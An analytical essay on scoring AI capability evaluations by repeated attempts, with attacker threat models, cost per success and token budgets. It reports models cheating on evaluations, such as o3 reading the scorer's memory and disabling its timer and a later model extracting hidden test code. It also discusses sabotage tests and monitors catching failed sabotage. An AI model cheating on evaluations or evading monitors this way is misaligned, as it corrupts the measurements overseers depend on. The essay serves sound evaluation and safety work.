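Choosing the most common answer can also fail on questions that suit the method, if the model makes one particular error more often than it gives the right answer. Suppose first that the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of ten wrong answers 6% of the time. In 40 attempts the right answer gets about 16 votes and each wrong one gets two or three, so the vote is nearly always right. Now suppose the model gives the right answer 30% of the time but makes one particular error 45% of the time. With 40 attempts the vote is right only about one time in eight, which is worse than a single attempt,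 and with a thousand it is practically never right. The chance that at least one of 40 attempts is right (pass@40) is still over 99.9%.

As the number of attempts grows, the score from voting approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. That explains the 43% in Iyengar's reanalysis. This is a problem for a safety test because voting can understate what the model is able to do. A question that the model gets right three times in ten can be counted as one it cannot answer.

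Best-of-n and self-consistency can submit a right answer only if some attempt produced one, so neither can score higher than pass@k on the same attempts. A bad scorer or an error shared by many attempts can even push them below pass@1. This is why Stein-Perlman's list of good practice describes them as weaker techniques than pass@k. They are still the more realistic measures when the person using the model could not recognise a right answer.

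### Guessing

Pass@k can mislead even with a perfect checker if an attempt can succeed by luck. A model that guesses at random on a question with four options is right 25% of the time. At least one guess is right 76% of the time with five tries and 94% of the time with ten, so a model with no knowledge would get a pass@10 score of 94% on a test made up of such questions.

The simplest remedy is to average the scores from all attempts. On multiple-choice questions, this reduces the noise in the estimate of pass@1 and keeps the average for a pure guesser at 25%. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes this approach for tests of biological and chemical knowledge. Google asked each question several times, shuffled the options in case the model favoured a position, and reported the overall share of right answers. Voting, which scores only the model's most common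 answer, doesn't raise a pure guesser's average above 25% either.

Evaluators who report pass@k on questions with few possible answers should report the score that random guessing would get alongside it. The same applies to any short answer that a model might guess correctly, such as a small whole number or the name of one file among twenty.

### Experts who choose the next step

A human expert can pick among finished attempts, as a scoring model does, but costs much more. Letting the expert choose during the task is more informative. In tests in 2024, Google DeepMind had a model propose several possible next steps, and an expert chose one for it to carry out.

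Having an expert choose among the model's proposals at every step raises the odds of success far more than choosing among complete attempts at the end. Take a task with ten steps, where each proposal has a 20% chance of being good and one bad step ruins the whole attempt. Working alone, the model succeeds about once in ten million attempts. If it offers eight proposals at every step and the expert always recognises a good one, it succeeds 16% of the time, a rate that no realistic number of complete attempts could match.

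Much of the skill behind the score may come from the expert, so the score does not measure what the model can do alone. But the evaluator can measure how much the expert contributes. Choosing one of eight proposals supplies at most three bits of information, the equivalent of three yes-or-no decisions, so an expert who chooses at all ten steps supplies at most 30 bits. A model whose first proposal is nearly always good needs almost no help. Two models that both fail a task alone may need very different amounts of help to complete it. If the amount falls from one model to the next, that is an early sign of progress that pass@1 would miss.

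The measure depends on who is choosing. A real expert sometimes overlooks a good proposal, and someone without the expert's knowledge would overlook more. The measure also assumes that the expert only chooses, and doesn't give hints or corrections, which can contain much more information than a choice among eight proposals and are harder to count.

### Graded tasks and the best of several runs

Some tasks have no clear line between success and failure. For example, if the task is to make a program faster, each run gets a score, and the evaluator can report either the average or the best score from k runs.

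The best score from k runs depends on both the average score and how much the scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of three runs is on average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, the best of ten about 1.5, and the best of a hundred about 2.5. A model whose scores vary widely therefore gains more from extra runs than a more consistent model with the same average.

METR's RE-Bench, from 2024, is the best-known test that scores models this way. AI agents and human experts both attempted its seven open-ended tasks in AI research engineering. METR fixed the total time for each task and took the best run within it. An evaluator can spend eight hours on one run, four two-hour runs or sixteen half-hour runs, and any of these is a fair comparison, in terms of time, with a person who has eight hours. Taking the best run is also realistic because the agents could see how the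 tasks were scored, so someone using the model for this work would know which run to keep.

The 2024 agents scored higher than the experts when both had two hours, but lower when both had eight. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of AI models on scientists' requests, attributes the reversal to people getting more out of extra time. A restart helps an agent that has taken a wrong approach, but the agent cannot build on its earlier work, as a person does over a long day, unless the new run can use what the agent learned in the last one.

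In November 2025, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had done better on RE-Bench than its Gemini 2.5 models, especially on two of the tasks. Its overall score was still "substantially below the alert threshold", the level at which Google thinks a model may reach a capability threshold before the next assessment.

*ResearchGym* (2026), a newer test built from published AI research, reports both the average and the best of three runs as a fraction of the best published result. On two of its tasks, the best of three runs by an agent using GPT-5 reached 93% to 96% of that result. Scores in this range don't necessarily indicate near-expert performance, because many of the scores above 90% were lower than that of the older method supplied in the agent's starting files. A best-of-k score should therefore be compared with the score of the starting method as well as the best published result.

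Picking the highest score also picks the luckiest run, unless the evaluator chooses on one set of data and measures on another. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka used separate data in their experiment with programs that predict flight delays. They discarded runs that had broken the rules, chose the best of three on one set of flights, and scored it on a million others from the same year. The score measured how well a program ranks late flights above punctual ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best of three typically scored 0.0081 higher than a single run, which is nearly the gap between the highest and lowest average scores among their six combinations of agent and model. On flights from the following year, the programs kept only about a third of their improvement over the starting code.

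### More attempts find more ways to cheat

Every checker can be fooled, and a model that makes more attempts has more chances to find out how. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how OpenAI's o3 fooled one. In one task, o3 had to write fast code whose output the scoring program would compare with a known correct result. o3's code searched the scoring program's memory for that result, returned it, and disabled the part of the system that timed the code.

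METR found cheating in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks, but in every run on one RE-Bench task. Across RE-Bench, cheating was more than 43 times as common as on HCAST. METR suggests this may be because the model could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench. Seeing the scoring function makes it realistic to take the best run, but it may also make cheating easier. METR tried telling o3 not to cheat on one RE-Bench task, speeding up a training program called LLM Foundry, and it had almost no effect. That task is also one of the two on which Gemini 3 Pro improved most. This is not evidence that Gemini cheated, but a high score on the task is weak evidence of capability until someone has read the run that produced it to check for cheating.

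Even if each run had only a 0.7% chance of cheating, there would be about a 50% chance of at least one instance in a hundred runs. Many of o3's attempts to cheat failed, but one successful cheat is enough to pass under pass@k. Best-of-k is worse still because a successful cheat often gets the highest score.

In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's data, 10 of 312 runs broke the task's rules on the use of data, for example by training on labelled flights that the agent was supposed to use only for evaluation. Those 10 included the seven highest scores. Discarding them lowered the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695, but hardly changed the spread between the averages for different combinations of agent and model. An evaluator could therefore overlook cheating on this scale without much harm when reporting averages, but not when reporting the best run, which in this case had cheated. Evaluators who report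 the best run have to check the runs before choosing it. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka did so by tracing how every submitted program used the data and reading each one that looked suspicious.

METR found some of o3's cheating by reading the runs with implausibly high scores. That does not work on tasks scored only as pass or fail, so for those METR had another model read the transcripts and then manually reviewed the ones it flagged. When METR compared the two methods on runs by an older model, each found cases of cheating that the other had missed.

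By 2026, the way evaluators treated cheating could decide the whole result. In June, METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model that METR had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to discover what was in the hidden tests. METR got three very different estimates of the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs.

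| How METR scored the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR did not think any of these ways of scoring cheating attempts gave a robust measurement. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, since it might have solved the task without the shortcut. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Excluding cheating attempts left no data for some of the long tasks, because cheating was so common on them, and those tasks matter most for estimating a long time horizon.

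METR still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, based on other test results that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI abilities. Its own time-horizon test contributed little to the decision. More attempts in the same environment would not have helped. The evaluator has to close the loopholes and rerun the tasks. It should also keep the transcripts of the cheating, because a model's success in extracting hidden source code from the system testing it is evidence of its ability to hack, whatever the task was meant to measure.

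## When repeated attempts match real use

A score from many attempts describes a real danger only if someone outside the test could make that many attempts too. Whether they could depends on five conditions:

- They can tell when an attempt has worked.
- A failed attempt leaves the target as it was, so the next one starts from the same position.
- Nobody punishes them or stops them for failing.
- Each attempt is cheap and quick.
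- There are many possible targets, and any of them will do.

The first condition, being able to recognise a success, is the hardest to do without, because someone who can't do this gains little from more attempts. The other conditions can partly substitute for one another. An attacker who loses each target after one failure can still make a thousand attempts if there are a thousand similar targets, but an attacker who wants a particular target needs failures to be harmless.

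In a test, most of these conditions hold by design. The flag confirms a success, the evaluator resets the machine after each attempt, nobody is guarding it, and the company pays for the computing. A high pass@k is therefore no evidence that an attacker would have the same conditions. The evaluator has to use the threat model to judge whether they would.

### Attackers who can retry and attackers who can't

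*When Success Rates Mislead*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking ability for clients including OpenAI, divides attackers along these lines. The first kind is a group with limited money and no state backing, which attacks many systems and is satisfied if it breaches a few. A failed cyberattack often leaves the target unchanged and still vulnerable. Victims struggle to prove who was responsible, and some attackers don't care about public accusations. Defenders also have to distinguish real threats from failed attacks and ordinary traffic, and thorough monitoring can cost more than the attack. Money is therefore the main limit on such a group, so Irregular wants evaluators to report the expected cost per success (the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded) alongside the success rate.

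The opposite case is a skilled group, often working for a state, that wants to get into one specific live system. One failed attempt can cause legal or political trouble, alert the defenders, lead them to strengthen the system, or close that route for good. This group needs a high chance of success within very few attempts, so a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts is nearly useless to it.

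Irregular considers the first kind of attacker more important for judging AI, because well-funded experts can already carry out targeted attacks. It would be a larger change if AI let weaker groups run many complex attacks at once. That is a good reason to report scores from many attempts, but not to drop pass@1. A model that made expert groups more reliable against well-guarded targets could also do great harm, and a score from many attempts would barely show the improvement if that score was already close to 100%.

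### When a failure can end the campaign

Most real attackers fall somewhere between these two cases, since they can fail a few times but not indefinitely. A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose each attempt has three possible outcomes. It succeeds with probability p, it gets the attacker caught or shut out with probability d, or it fails harmlessly and the attacker tries again. Harmless failures only use up time, so the chance of ever succeeding depends on which of the other two outcomes comes first:

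chance of ever succeeding = p / (p + d)

| Chance that an attempt ends the campaign (d) | p = 1% | p = 10% | p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 50% | 91% | 98% |
| 5% | 17% | 67% | 91% |
| 20% | 5% | 33% | 71% |

If nobody is watching, all three models in the table will succeed eventually, and a better model only saves the attacker time and money. Against a defender who stops one attempt in five, raising p from 1% to 10% raises the chance of ever succeeding from 5% to 33%. Reliability on a single attempt therefore helps attackers most when they face good defences.

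An attacker who makes at most k attempts has a lower chance of success, equal to the figure above multiplied by 1 − (1 − p − d)^k. With p at 1% and d at 5%, this gives 8% for ten attempts and 17% for a hundred. Ordinary pass@k, which ignores detection, gives 10% and 63%. The difference is small at ten attempts, but at a hundred pass@k overstates the chance almost fourfold.

Under this model, evaluators who want to report a single score can use pass@k with k set to 1/d, which approximates the attacker's chance of success when p is much smaller than d. If d is 5% and p is 1%, k is 20 and pass@20 is 18%, close to the attacker's actual chance of 17%. The approximation overstates the danger when p is as large as d. If both are 5%, pass@20 is 64%, but the attacker's actual chance is 50%.

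The main difficulty is measuring d, which depends on the defender at least as much as on the model. An evaluator who can't measure it can still report results for several plausible values. The value of d is also unlikely to stay constant, since defenders may watch more closely after each failure, which raises d. If the attacker learns from failures, p rises too.

Detection is much less effective when an attacker has many targets. If being caught at one target has no effect at the others, an attacker with a 17% chance against each of ten targets has an 84% chance of getting into at least one. An attacker can also launch many attempts at once, before anyone has time to react. Fifty simultaneous attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, succeed at least once about 40% of the time, well above the 17% limit for an attacker who makes them one after another. Neither calculation holds if targets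 share defences. For example, a software company that notices the first attack may repair the flaw for all its customers.

### Practising on a copy

Even an attacker who gets only one attempt at the live target may be able to make many attempts beforehand. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes environments that an attacker can reset ("non-stateful") from those that retain the effects of earlier actions ("stateful"). Someone who takes apart a program on their own computer, or checks password guesses against a stolen file of scrambled passwords, can start again as often as they like. They can't do this with a login page that locks the account after several wrong passwords, or a website that blocks an address after a suspicious request.

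Wei and colleagues treat an attacker in the second kind of environment as having one attempt, but add that the attacker can first study the target, build a copy of it, and improve the AI system on the copy. One operation can therefore include both kinds of environment, and neither pass@1 nor pass@k describes it well.

Suppose a model finds a working exploit in 2% of its attempts on a private copy of some software. With that exploit, it gets through the live network unnoticed 30% of the time. Two hundred private attempts will produce an exploit 98% of the time, so the whole attack succeeds about 29% of the time with only one attempt on the live network. An evaluator who tested the two steps as a single task would get a pass@1 of 0.6% and a pass@200 of 70%. Scoring the steps separately would be better, with many attempts for the private step and one for the live step.

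### Five ways to improve an attacking system

Retrying is also only one way to spend a small budget. Wei and colleagues tested five methods that an attacker could use without expert help or a stronger model:

1. Make more independent attempts.
2. Allow more rounds in each attempt, where a round is one action by the model and the result it gets back.
3. Rewrite the prompt after each failure. The model reads the record of its failed attempt and writes down one thing to stop doing and up to three things to try, which go into the next prompt.
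4. Train the model on its own successes from practice tasks.
5. Have the model redesign the software around it, including how it plans and uses tools, and keep the design that does best on practice tasks.

The experiments tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an openly available model from Alibaba, on three sets of capture-the-flag exercises. Scores rose substantially as the number of attempts increased from one to ten, with the usual diminishing returns. Allowing 30 rounds per attempt instead of 10 had a similar effect. But extra rounds were wasted when the model got stuck repeating the same command, which a fresh attempt can avoid.

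The third method did better than independent attempts, even though it adds only one short step after each failure. Training on just 33 successful practice runs also worked. After five passes through those runs, the trained model beat the original on new tasks at every number of attempts tested. After ten passes, its pass@1 on the practice tasks was higher still, but its pass@k for larger k fell because its attempts had become too similar. The redesigned software also improved pass@1, though the results varied a lot between designs.

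Wei and colleagues gave each method eight hours on an Nvidia H100 chip, which cost less than $36. They tested the methods on 36 exercises from a competition for high school students. The unimproved system solved 58% of them on a single attempt. The best method, rewriting the prompt, raised that to at least 81%, a relative increase of more than 40%.

Part of this gain comes from the change in scoring rule. The 58% is for one attempt, while the budget paid for up to 15 attempts with rewritten prompts, or 33 independent ones, and counted a single success as enough. The comparison is fair for an attacker who can reset the environment, because the extra attempts are part of what the $36 buys. An attacker with one chance gets less from the same money. Raising the number of rounds stopped helping at about 40, and training used up most of the budget. The 40% figure is specific to a model that started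 at 58%. Current models are far stronger, and a model that already solved 95% of these exercises could not improve by that much.

A real attacker can achieve more in k attempts than pass@k suggests, because pass@k assumes that every attempt starts afresh, whereas an attacker can learn from earlier failures. Wei concludes in *The “Bubble” of Risk* that when companies sell access to a model, letting customers fine-tune it or query it repeatedly gives attackers more room to improve it.

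Wei and colleagues recommend that evaluators increase the number of attempts and rounds until the score stops rising, and that they show it has stopped. This advice is sound for environments that can be reset, but it may be impossible to follow. Brown and colleagues found that scores on tests with a few very hard tasks can keep rising slowly for thousands of attempts. In such cases, it is better to stop at the number of attempts a plausible attacker could make.

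### Three counting rules in one report

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in March, shows how one developer handles these differences. OpenAI found that past cyberattacks that caused severe harm had each required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently. It tests each skill with a different set of tasks and a different rule for counting successes.

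| Test | Skill | Counting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Professional capture-the-flag exercises | Finding and using flaws | pass@12, from 16 attempts |
| CVE-Bench (flaws in real web applications) | Consistency | pass@1, from 3 attempts |
| Cyber Range (simulated networks) | Complete attacks | At least one success in 16 attempts |

The first rule suits its task because capture-the-flag exercises are mostly puzzles that an attacker could work on privately. But OpenAI's description is slightly ambiguous, because it refers to pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts" (a rollout is an attempt). If that means the best 12 of the 16 attempts, the rule amounts to pass@16, since the best 12 always include a success if there was one.

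On CVE-Bench, the model has to probe a web application from outside, without seeing its code. OpenAI says it uses pass@1 because consistency affects how much it costs to find flaws and may help an attacker avoid defences that look for large numbers of attempts. The second reason matches the detection model above, but pass@1 is a crude measure of stealth. A single attempt can contain hundreds of requests to the application, and a model that succeeds every time may still set off many alarms. Measuring stealth directly would require counting the alarms each attempt sets off.

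In one of the 15 Cyber Range scenarios, the model has to work out a network's detection rules and evade them, and it is temporarily locked out if it triggers too many defences at once. GPT-5.4 and two earlier OpenAI models failed this scenario in all 16 attempts. OpenAI cautions that the range as a whole does not represent a well-defended target, where monitoring could interrupt the attack.

The rule for the simulated networks is the most generous of the three, even though a live network is where 15 failures would hurt an intruder most. The rule is unrealistic as a description of a real attack, but it makes more sense as a precaution because it reduces the risk of missing an ability that appears only occasionally.

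It also makes the results unstable, which was METR's objection to rules of this kind. A model that succeeds in 5% of its attempts at a scenario will pass it 56% of the time. That could explain why GPT-5.2-Codex passed the Leaked Token scenario while its successor GPT-5.3-Codex failed it. GPT-5.4 passed 11 of the 15 scenarios and GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12, which is no evidence of a real difference. Even 16 straight failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 17% per attempt. Publishing the number of successes in each scenario, instead of just pass or fail, would solve much of this problem without any extra testing.

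OpenAI treats strong results on all three tests as necessary, but not sufficient, for High capability in cybersecurity, the level at which it adds stronger safeguards. A low pass@1 on CVE-Bench could therefore keep a model below High by itself, even if the model was good enough for Irregular's first kind of attacker, who doesn't need consistency. This made no difference for GPT-5.4, which met OpenAI's indicative thresholds on all three tests, and OpenAI applied the safeguards. It could matter for a capable but erratic model, and reporting pass@k on CVE-Bench as well would guard against missing one.

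In Irregular's own tests of GPT-5.4, which OpenAI summarises in the same report, the model succeeded in 11% of its attempts on average across a set of long, realistic attack scenarios, but it solved 5 of the 11 scenarios at least once. The 11% is closer to what a group with one chance at one target could expect, and the 5 of 11 is closer to what a group that can keep trying could achieve.

OpenAI had already calculated pass@12 from 16 attempts when testing its o3 and o4-mini models in 2025. Anyone comparing GPT-5.4's results with those of a later model has to check that all three rules are the same.

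### Laboratory work

In biology, asking a model for advice again is much easier than repeating an experiment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far of whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with their safety filters turned off. The five tasks used harmless materials to imitate the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

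Participants could attempt each task as often as they liked within 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could have missed a sizeable effect in either direction. Using all five tasks together, Hong and colleagues estimate that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

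The number of attempts that successful participants needed was small:

| Task | Median attempts, internet only | Median attempts, with AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 8 | 5 |
| Growing cells | 4 | 3 |
| Assembling DNA | 2 | 2 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 2 | 2 |
| Measuring RNA | 2 | 2 |

Most participants never completed the last three tasks, and the medians leave out people who would have needed a tenth attempt but ran out of time, so these figures don't mean that the tasks were easy. A pass@10 or pass@100 score allows far more attempts than anyone could make here. The models seemed to help most with growing cells, where the group with models succeeded about six days sooner on average, and with fewer attempts. When attempts are this slow, one benefit of a good model is that its user needs fewer of them.

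Recognising success is also harder than in hacking. Participants in the DNA task could find out within a day whether an attempt had worked by sending samples to a sequencing company, but many could not judge the model's advice before spending days on it. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with access to the models submitted their first request for materials sooner than those without, but asked for the correct materials at about the same rate. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to notice a wrong answer or to ask the right follow-up question.

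Suppose a model gives the right advice in one answer out of ten. A beginner who can't tell which answer is right would have to test them in the laboratory one by one, which could take more than two months at a week per test. For this user, the realistic score on a biology question is close to pass@1, or to majority vote if the user asks repeatedly and follows the most common answer. A pass@5 score, which Anthropic has reported for a virology test, better describes the results of an expert who can spot the one good answer among five.

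The results are specific to mid-2025 models. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026) reviews the participants' conversations with the models and finds that wrong advice was frequent, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. It also reports that advice has since become more accurate. For example, a 2026 model chose the right DNA fragments and assembly method where a mid-2025 model had chosen wrong ones. If the first answer is usually right, a beginner's inability to compare answers matters much less.

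Automation could also allow more physical attempts. *OpenAI's GPT-5 autonomously ran 36,000 protein synthesis experiments* (Buntz, 2026) describes how GPT-5 designed experiments for a robotic laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks, to make a common test protein more cheaply. The laboratory tried 36,000 different reaction mixtures in six months and scored each one by its fluorescence. But the model had only six rounds, roughly one a month, in which to learn from earlier results. The project also had a commercial laboratory's equipment and staff, who prepared the chemicals and oversaw the work. A person trying to make a weapon in secret would have trouble getting the same access, and growing a virus is harder to divide into thousands of small, identical tests.

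### AI research

Repeated attempts are most realistic in AI research, where the worry is that a model could automate much of a developer's own research and speed up progress beyond what anyone can oversee. The developer owns the computers, a failed experiment does no damage, and many experiments can run at the same time. Results can often be scored, for example by how fast a program runs or how well a newly trained model predicts text. The main limits are the cost of large experiments and the risk that a trick that works in a small experiment will not work at full scale.

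OpenAI nevertheless scores one of its tests by pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt. The test gives models 20 problems that each delayed a major project at the company by at least a day, such as an unexplained drop in performance, and asks for the cause. The best result, from GPT-5.2-Codex, was 8.33%. Whether one attempt is the right number depends on how quickly an engineer can check a diagnosis. If a short rerun is enough, a team could collect ten diagnoses and test them all in an afternoon, and pass@10 would better measure how useful the model is. If checking means restarting a training run that takes weeks, the first answer has to be right. Both kinds of problem occur, so reporting both scores would be reasonable.

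### Sabotage by the model itself

A model that tries to undermine its own developer is more like the state group with one monitored target. A developer that catches it once can retrain or withdraw the model, which stops every copy.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, measured how well GPT-5.4 could carry out sabotage in a simple simulation. The model's mean score was 0.56, and the best of ten attempts scored 0.74. The best-of-ten score is realistic only if someone can discard the nine worse attempts. A model working inside a company can't take back a clumsy act of sabotage that a colleague has already seen, so the mean is usually more realistic. The gap of 0.18 between the two scores is moderate. If scores on a task follow a bell curve, it corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.12, so the model performed fairly consistently.

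The higher figure would be more relevant in three circumstances. The model might be able to rehearse privately before it acts, as an attacker does on a copy of the target. Many copies might act at the same time before the developer notices any of them. And a failed act of sabotage may look like an ordinary programming mistake, so that failing has little consequence for the model. How well the model hides its failures therefore matters as much as its score, and OpenAI notes that Apollo's results don't directly test whether the model can conceal sabotage or evade detection. Before choosing between the two figures, an evaluator needs an estimate of how often a monitor would catch a failed attempt.

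### Persuasion

Persuasion attempts are usually repeated across different people. A model can send the same appeal to a million people, and one person's refusal has little effect on whether the next person agrees. If the aim is to change many minds or collect many small payments, the expected number of successes is the number of people multiplied by the average success rate. The right score is then the average success rate over single attempts, and pass@k adds no useful information.

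Pass@k is relevant when one success is enough, as when a fraudster needs the password of any employee at a company. If each employee has a 1% chance of giving in, approaching 200 of them will work 87% of the time. But if the fraudster approaches them one at a time and each has a 5% chance of alerting a security team that ends the attempt, the chance of success falls to 17%, even if the company has more employees to approach.

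## What repeated attempts cost, and how to set the budget

An attacker who can retry freely and doesn't mind being noticed is limited only by money. For that attacker, the cost of a success matters more than the success rate, and evaluators can calculate that cost from records they already keep.

### Expected cost per success

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, someone who keeps trying needs 1/p attempts on average. If an attempt costs c on average, then

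expected cost per success = c / p

This gives the same result as dividing the total cost by the number of successes. Irregular provides two examples from its own hacking challenges.

| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost of an attempt | Average cost of a successful attempt | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting misused cryptography | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Spreading through a network and exploiting a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

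Many criminals could afford either price, even though both success rates look low. Irregular concludes that evaluators should treat such challenges as practically solved. That is reasonable only if the attacker can fail and retry without alerting the defender.

The expected cost is an average, and the actual cost varies widely with luck. On the cryptography challenge, half of all attackers would succeed within 41 attempts, for about $156, but one in twenty would still have failed after 175 attempts and about $670. When each attempt has a small chance of success, being 95% sure of at least one success takes about three times the expected cost.

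The estimate is also unreliable when it is based on few successes. A rate of 4.16% could come from one success in 24 attempts. If it did, the 95% interval for p runs from 0.1% to 21%, and the expected cost could be anywhere from $190 to $38,000.

Failed attempts account for most of the cost because they usually continue until they hit a limit, while a successful attempt stops when it reaches the goal. On the network challenge, Irregular allowed 1,000 turns per attempt (a turn is one action by the model and its result), and failures cost about $42 each. If every successful attempt had cost less than $10, a $10 limit would have brought the expected cost below $240. The $965 therefore partly reflects the limit Irregular chose.

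Evaluators should calculate the cost per success separately for each task. Suppose attempts cost $1 each, and the model succeeds half the time on one task and 1% of the time on another. With equal numbers of attempts at both, the pooled cost is about $4 per success, but a success on the harder task costs $100 on average.

The dollar figures also go out of date. Irregular notes that a success costing $500 today might cost $50 in a year, and suggests reporting token counts as well. But tokens don't all cost the same. *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026), a paper on structuring a model's reasoning, gives prices for GPT-5.4 Mini of $0.75 per million tokens read and $4.50 per million written. At those prices, 50 million tokens could cost between $37.50 and $225, so a report should count tokens read and tokens written separately.

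Costs also differ between attackers. A skilled group with its own tools may pay less per success than the evaluator did, and a beginner who can't reproduce the evaluator's setup may pay more. Irregular recommends a margin for such differences. Irregular sells evaluations, so it benefits if developers want more thorough ones. Outsiders can check its formula but not its success rates, because the challenges are private.

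### When every attempt fails

With no successes, the formula gives no finite estimate, but the money spent still sets a lower limit on the expected cost per success. After n straight failures, where n is at least ten or so, the one-sided 95% upper limit on p is roughly 3/n. The corresponding lower limit on cost is roughly c × n / 3, or a third of the total spending.

Irregular contrasts a task that remains unsolved after $10,000 of tokens with one that the evaluator abandoned after $2. By this rule, $10,000 of straight failures puts the expected cost above about $3,300, while $2 of failures shows almost nothing about it.

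An evaluator can use the same rule to set a budget. If the attackers in the threat model could afford $1,000 per success, showing that a task would cost them more than that takes about $3,000 of consecutive failures on that task, or 300 attempts at $10 each. Ten failures at $10 each show only that a success costs more than about $39. By this standard, a test of 50 tasks, all of which the model fails, would cost $150,000.

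Evaluators can save money by moving on from a task as soon as the model has solved it once. The total spent up to that point equals, on average, the expected cost per success. But the success rate calculated from the same attempts is too high on average. If the true success rate is 10% per attempt, one success divided by the number of attempts it took averages about 26%. Evaluators who stop early should report the cost and leave out the rate.

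### Larger budgets for each attempt

More attempts won't help if each one ends before the model can finish. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular tested how much this matters in hacking, and published the results in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Each ran some of its private tasks on models released before and during November 2025, with AISI allowing 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowing 1,000 turns. A model can't process that much text at once, so AISI's software condensed the earlier parts of long attempts, and Irregular did something similar.

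The recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, while older models gained less. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. The success rate rose with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Going from 25 million tokens to 50 million therefore adds about as much as going from 1 million to 2 million, but uses 25 times as many additional tokens.

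Single attempts were still cheap. Each attempt in AISI's tests cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. In Irregular's tests, attempts cost from under $1 on easy challenges to nearly $100 on a few hard ones. Repeating long attempts over many tasks is what makes testing expensive.

AISI acknowledges that the tasks were all in hacking, that the experiment could not fully separate the model's contribution from that of the software around it, and that there were too few attempts to estimate success rates precisely. The shortage of attempts also affects the 8% figure, because some of the late successes may be due to chance. A model that first solved a task at 30 million tokens might have solved it at 5 million in another attempt.

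On other tests, the benefit of a larger token budget varies. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a later AISI study, found that all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens on 71 capture-the-flag tasks. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 points. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software repair, raising it from 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 points. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), which describes an international joint testing exercise, reports a counterexample within hacking, where one model gained almost nothing from a much larger budget on Cybench, a set of professional capture-the-flag challenges.

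A larger budget helps only if the model can use it, and newer models generally can. A limit that was generous for last year's model may be too tight for this year's, so evaluators have to recheck it for each new model.

### Many short attempts or one long one

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. An evaluator could use the tokens for one long attempt to make 25 short ones instead. Whether that solves more tasks depends on how the 5% success rate is spread across them.

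| What short attempts can do | 25 short attempts | One long attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Every task has a 5% chance | 72% | 30% |
| 30% of tasks have a 17% chance, the rest none | 30% | 30% |
| A twentieth of tasks always succeed, the rest never | 5% | 30% |

The average score of 5% is the same in all three rows, so it can't settle the question.

McFadyen and colleagues compared one attempt using the whole token budget with ten attempts using a tenth of it each, scored by pass@10. They tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks outside hacking.

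| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Total budget at which ten become better |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 tokens |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |
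| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |

The percentages are for the largest budget on each benchmark. Below the budget in the last column, one long attempt did better than several short ones. On the last three benchmarks, the model works in an environment that keeps the results of its earlier actions, and short attempts caught up only near the top of the budget range. Hacking tasks are more like these benchmarks than like question answering, so splitting a modest budget into ten attempts would probably lower a hacking score.

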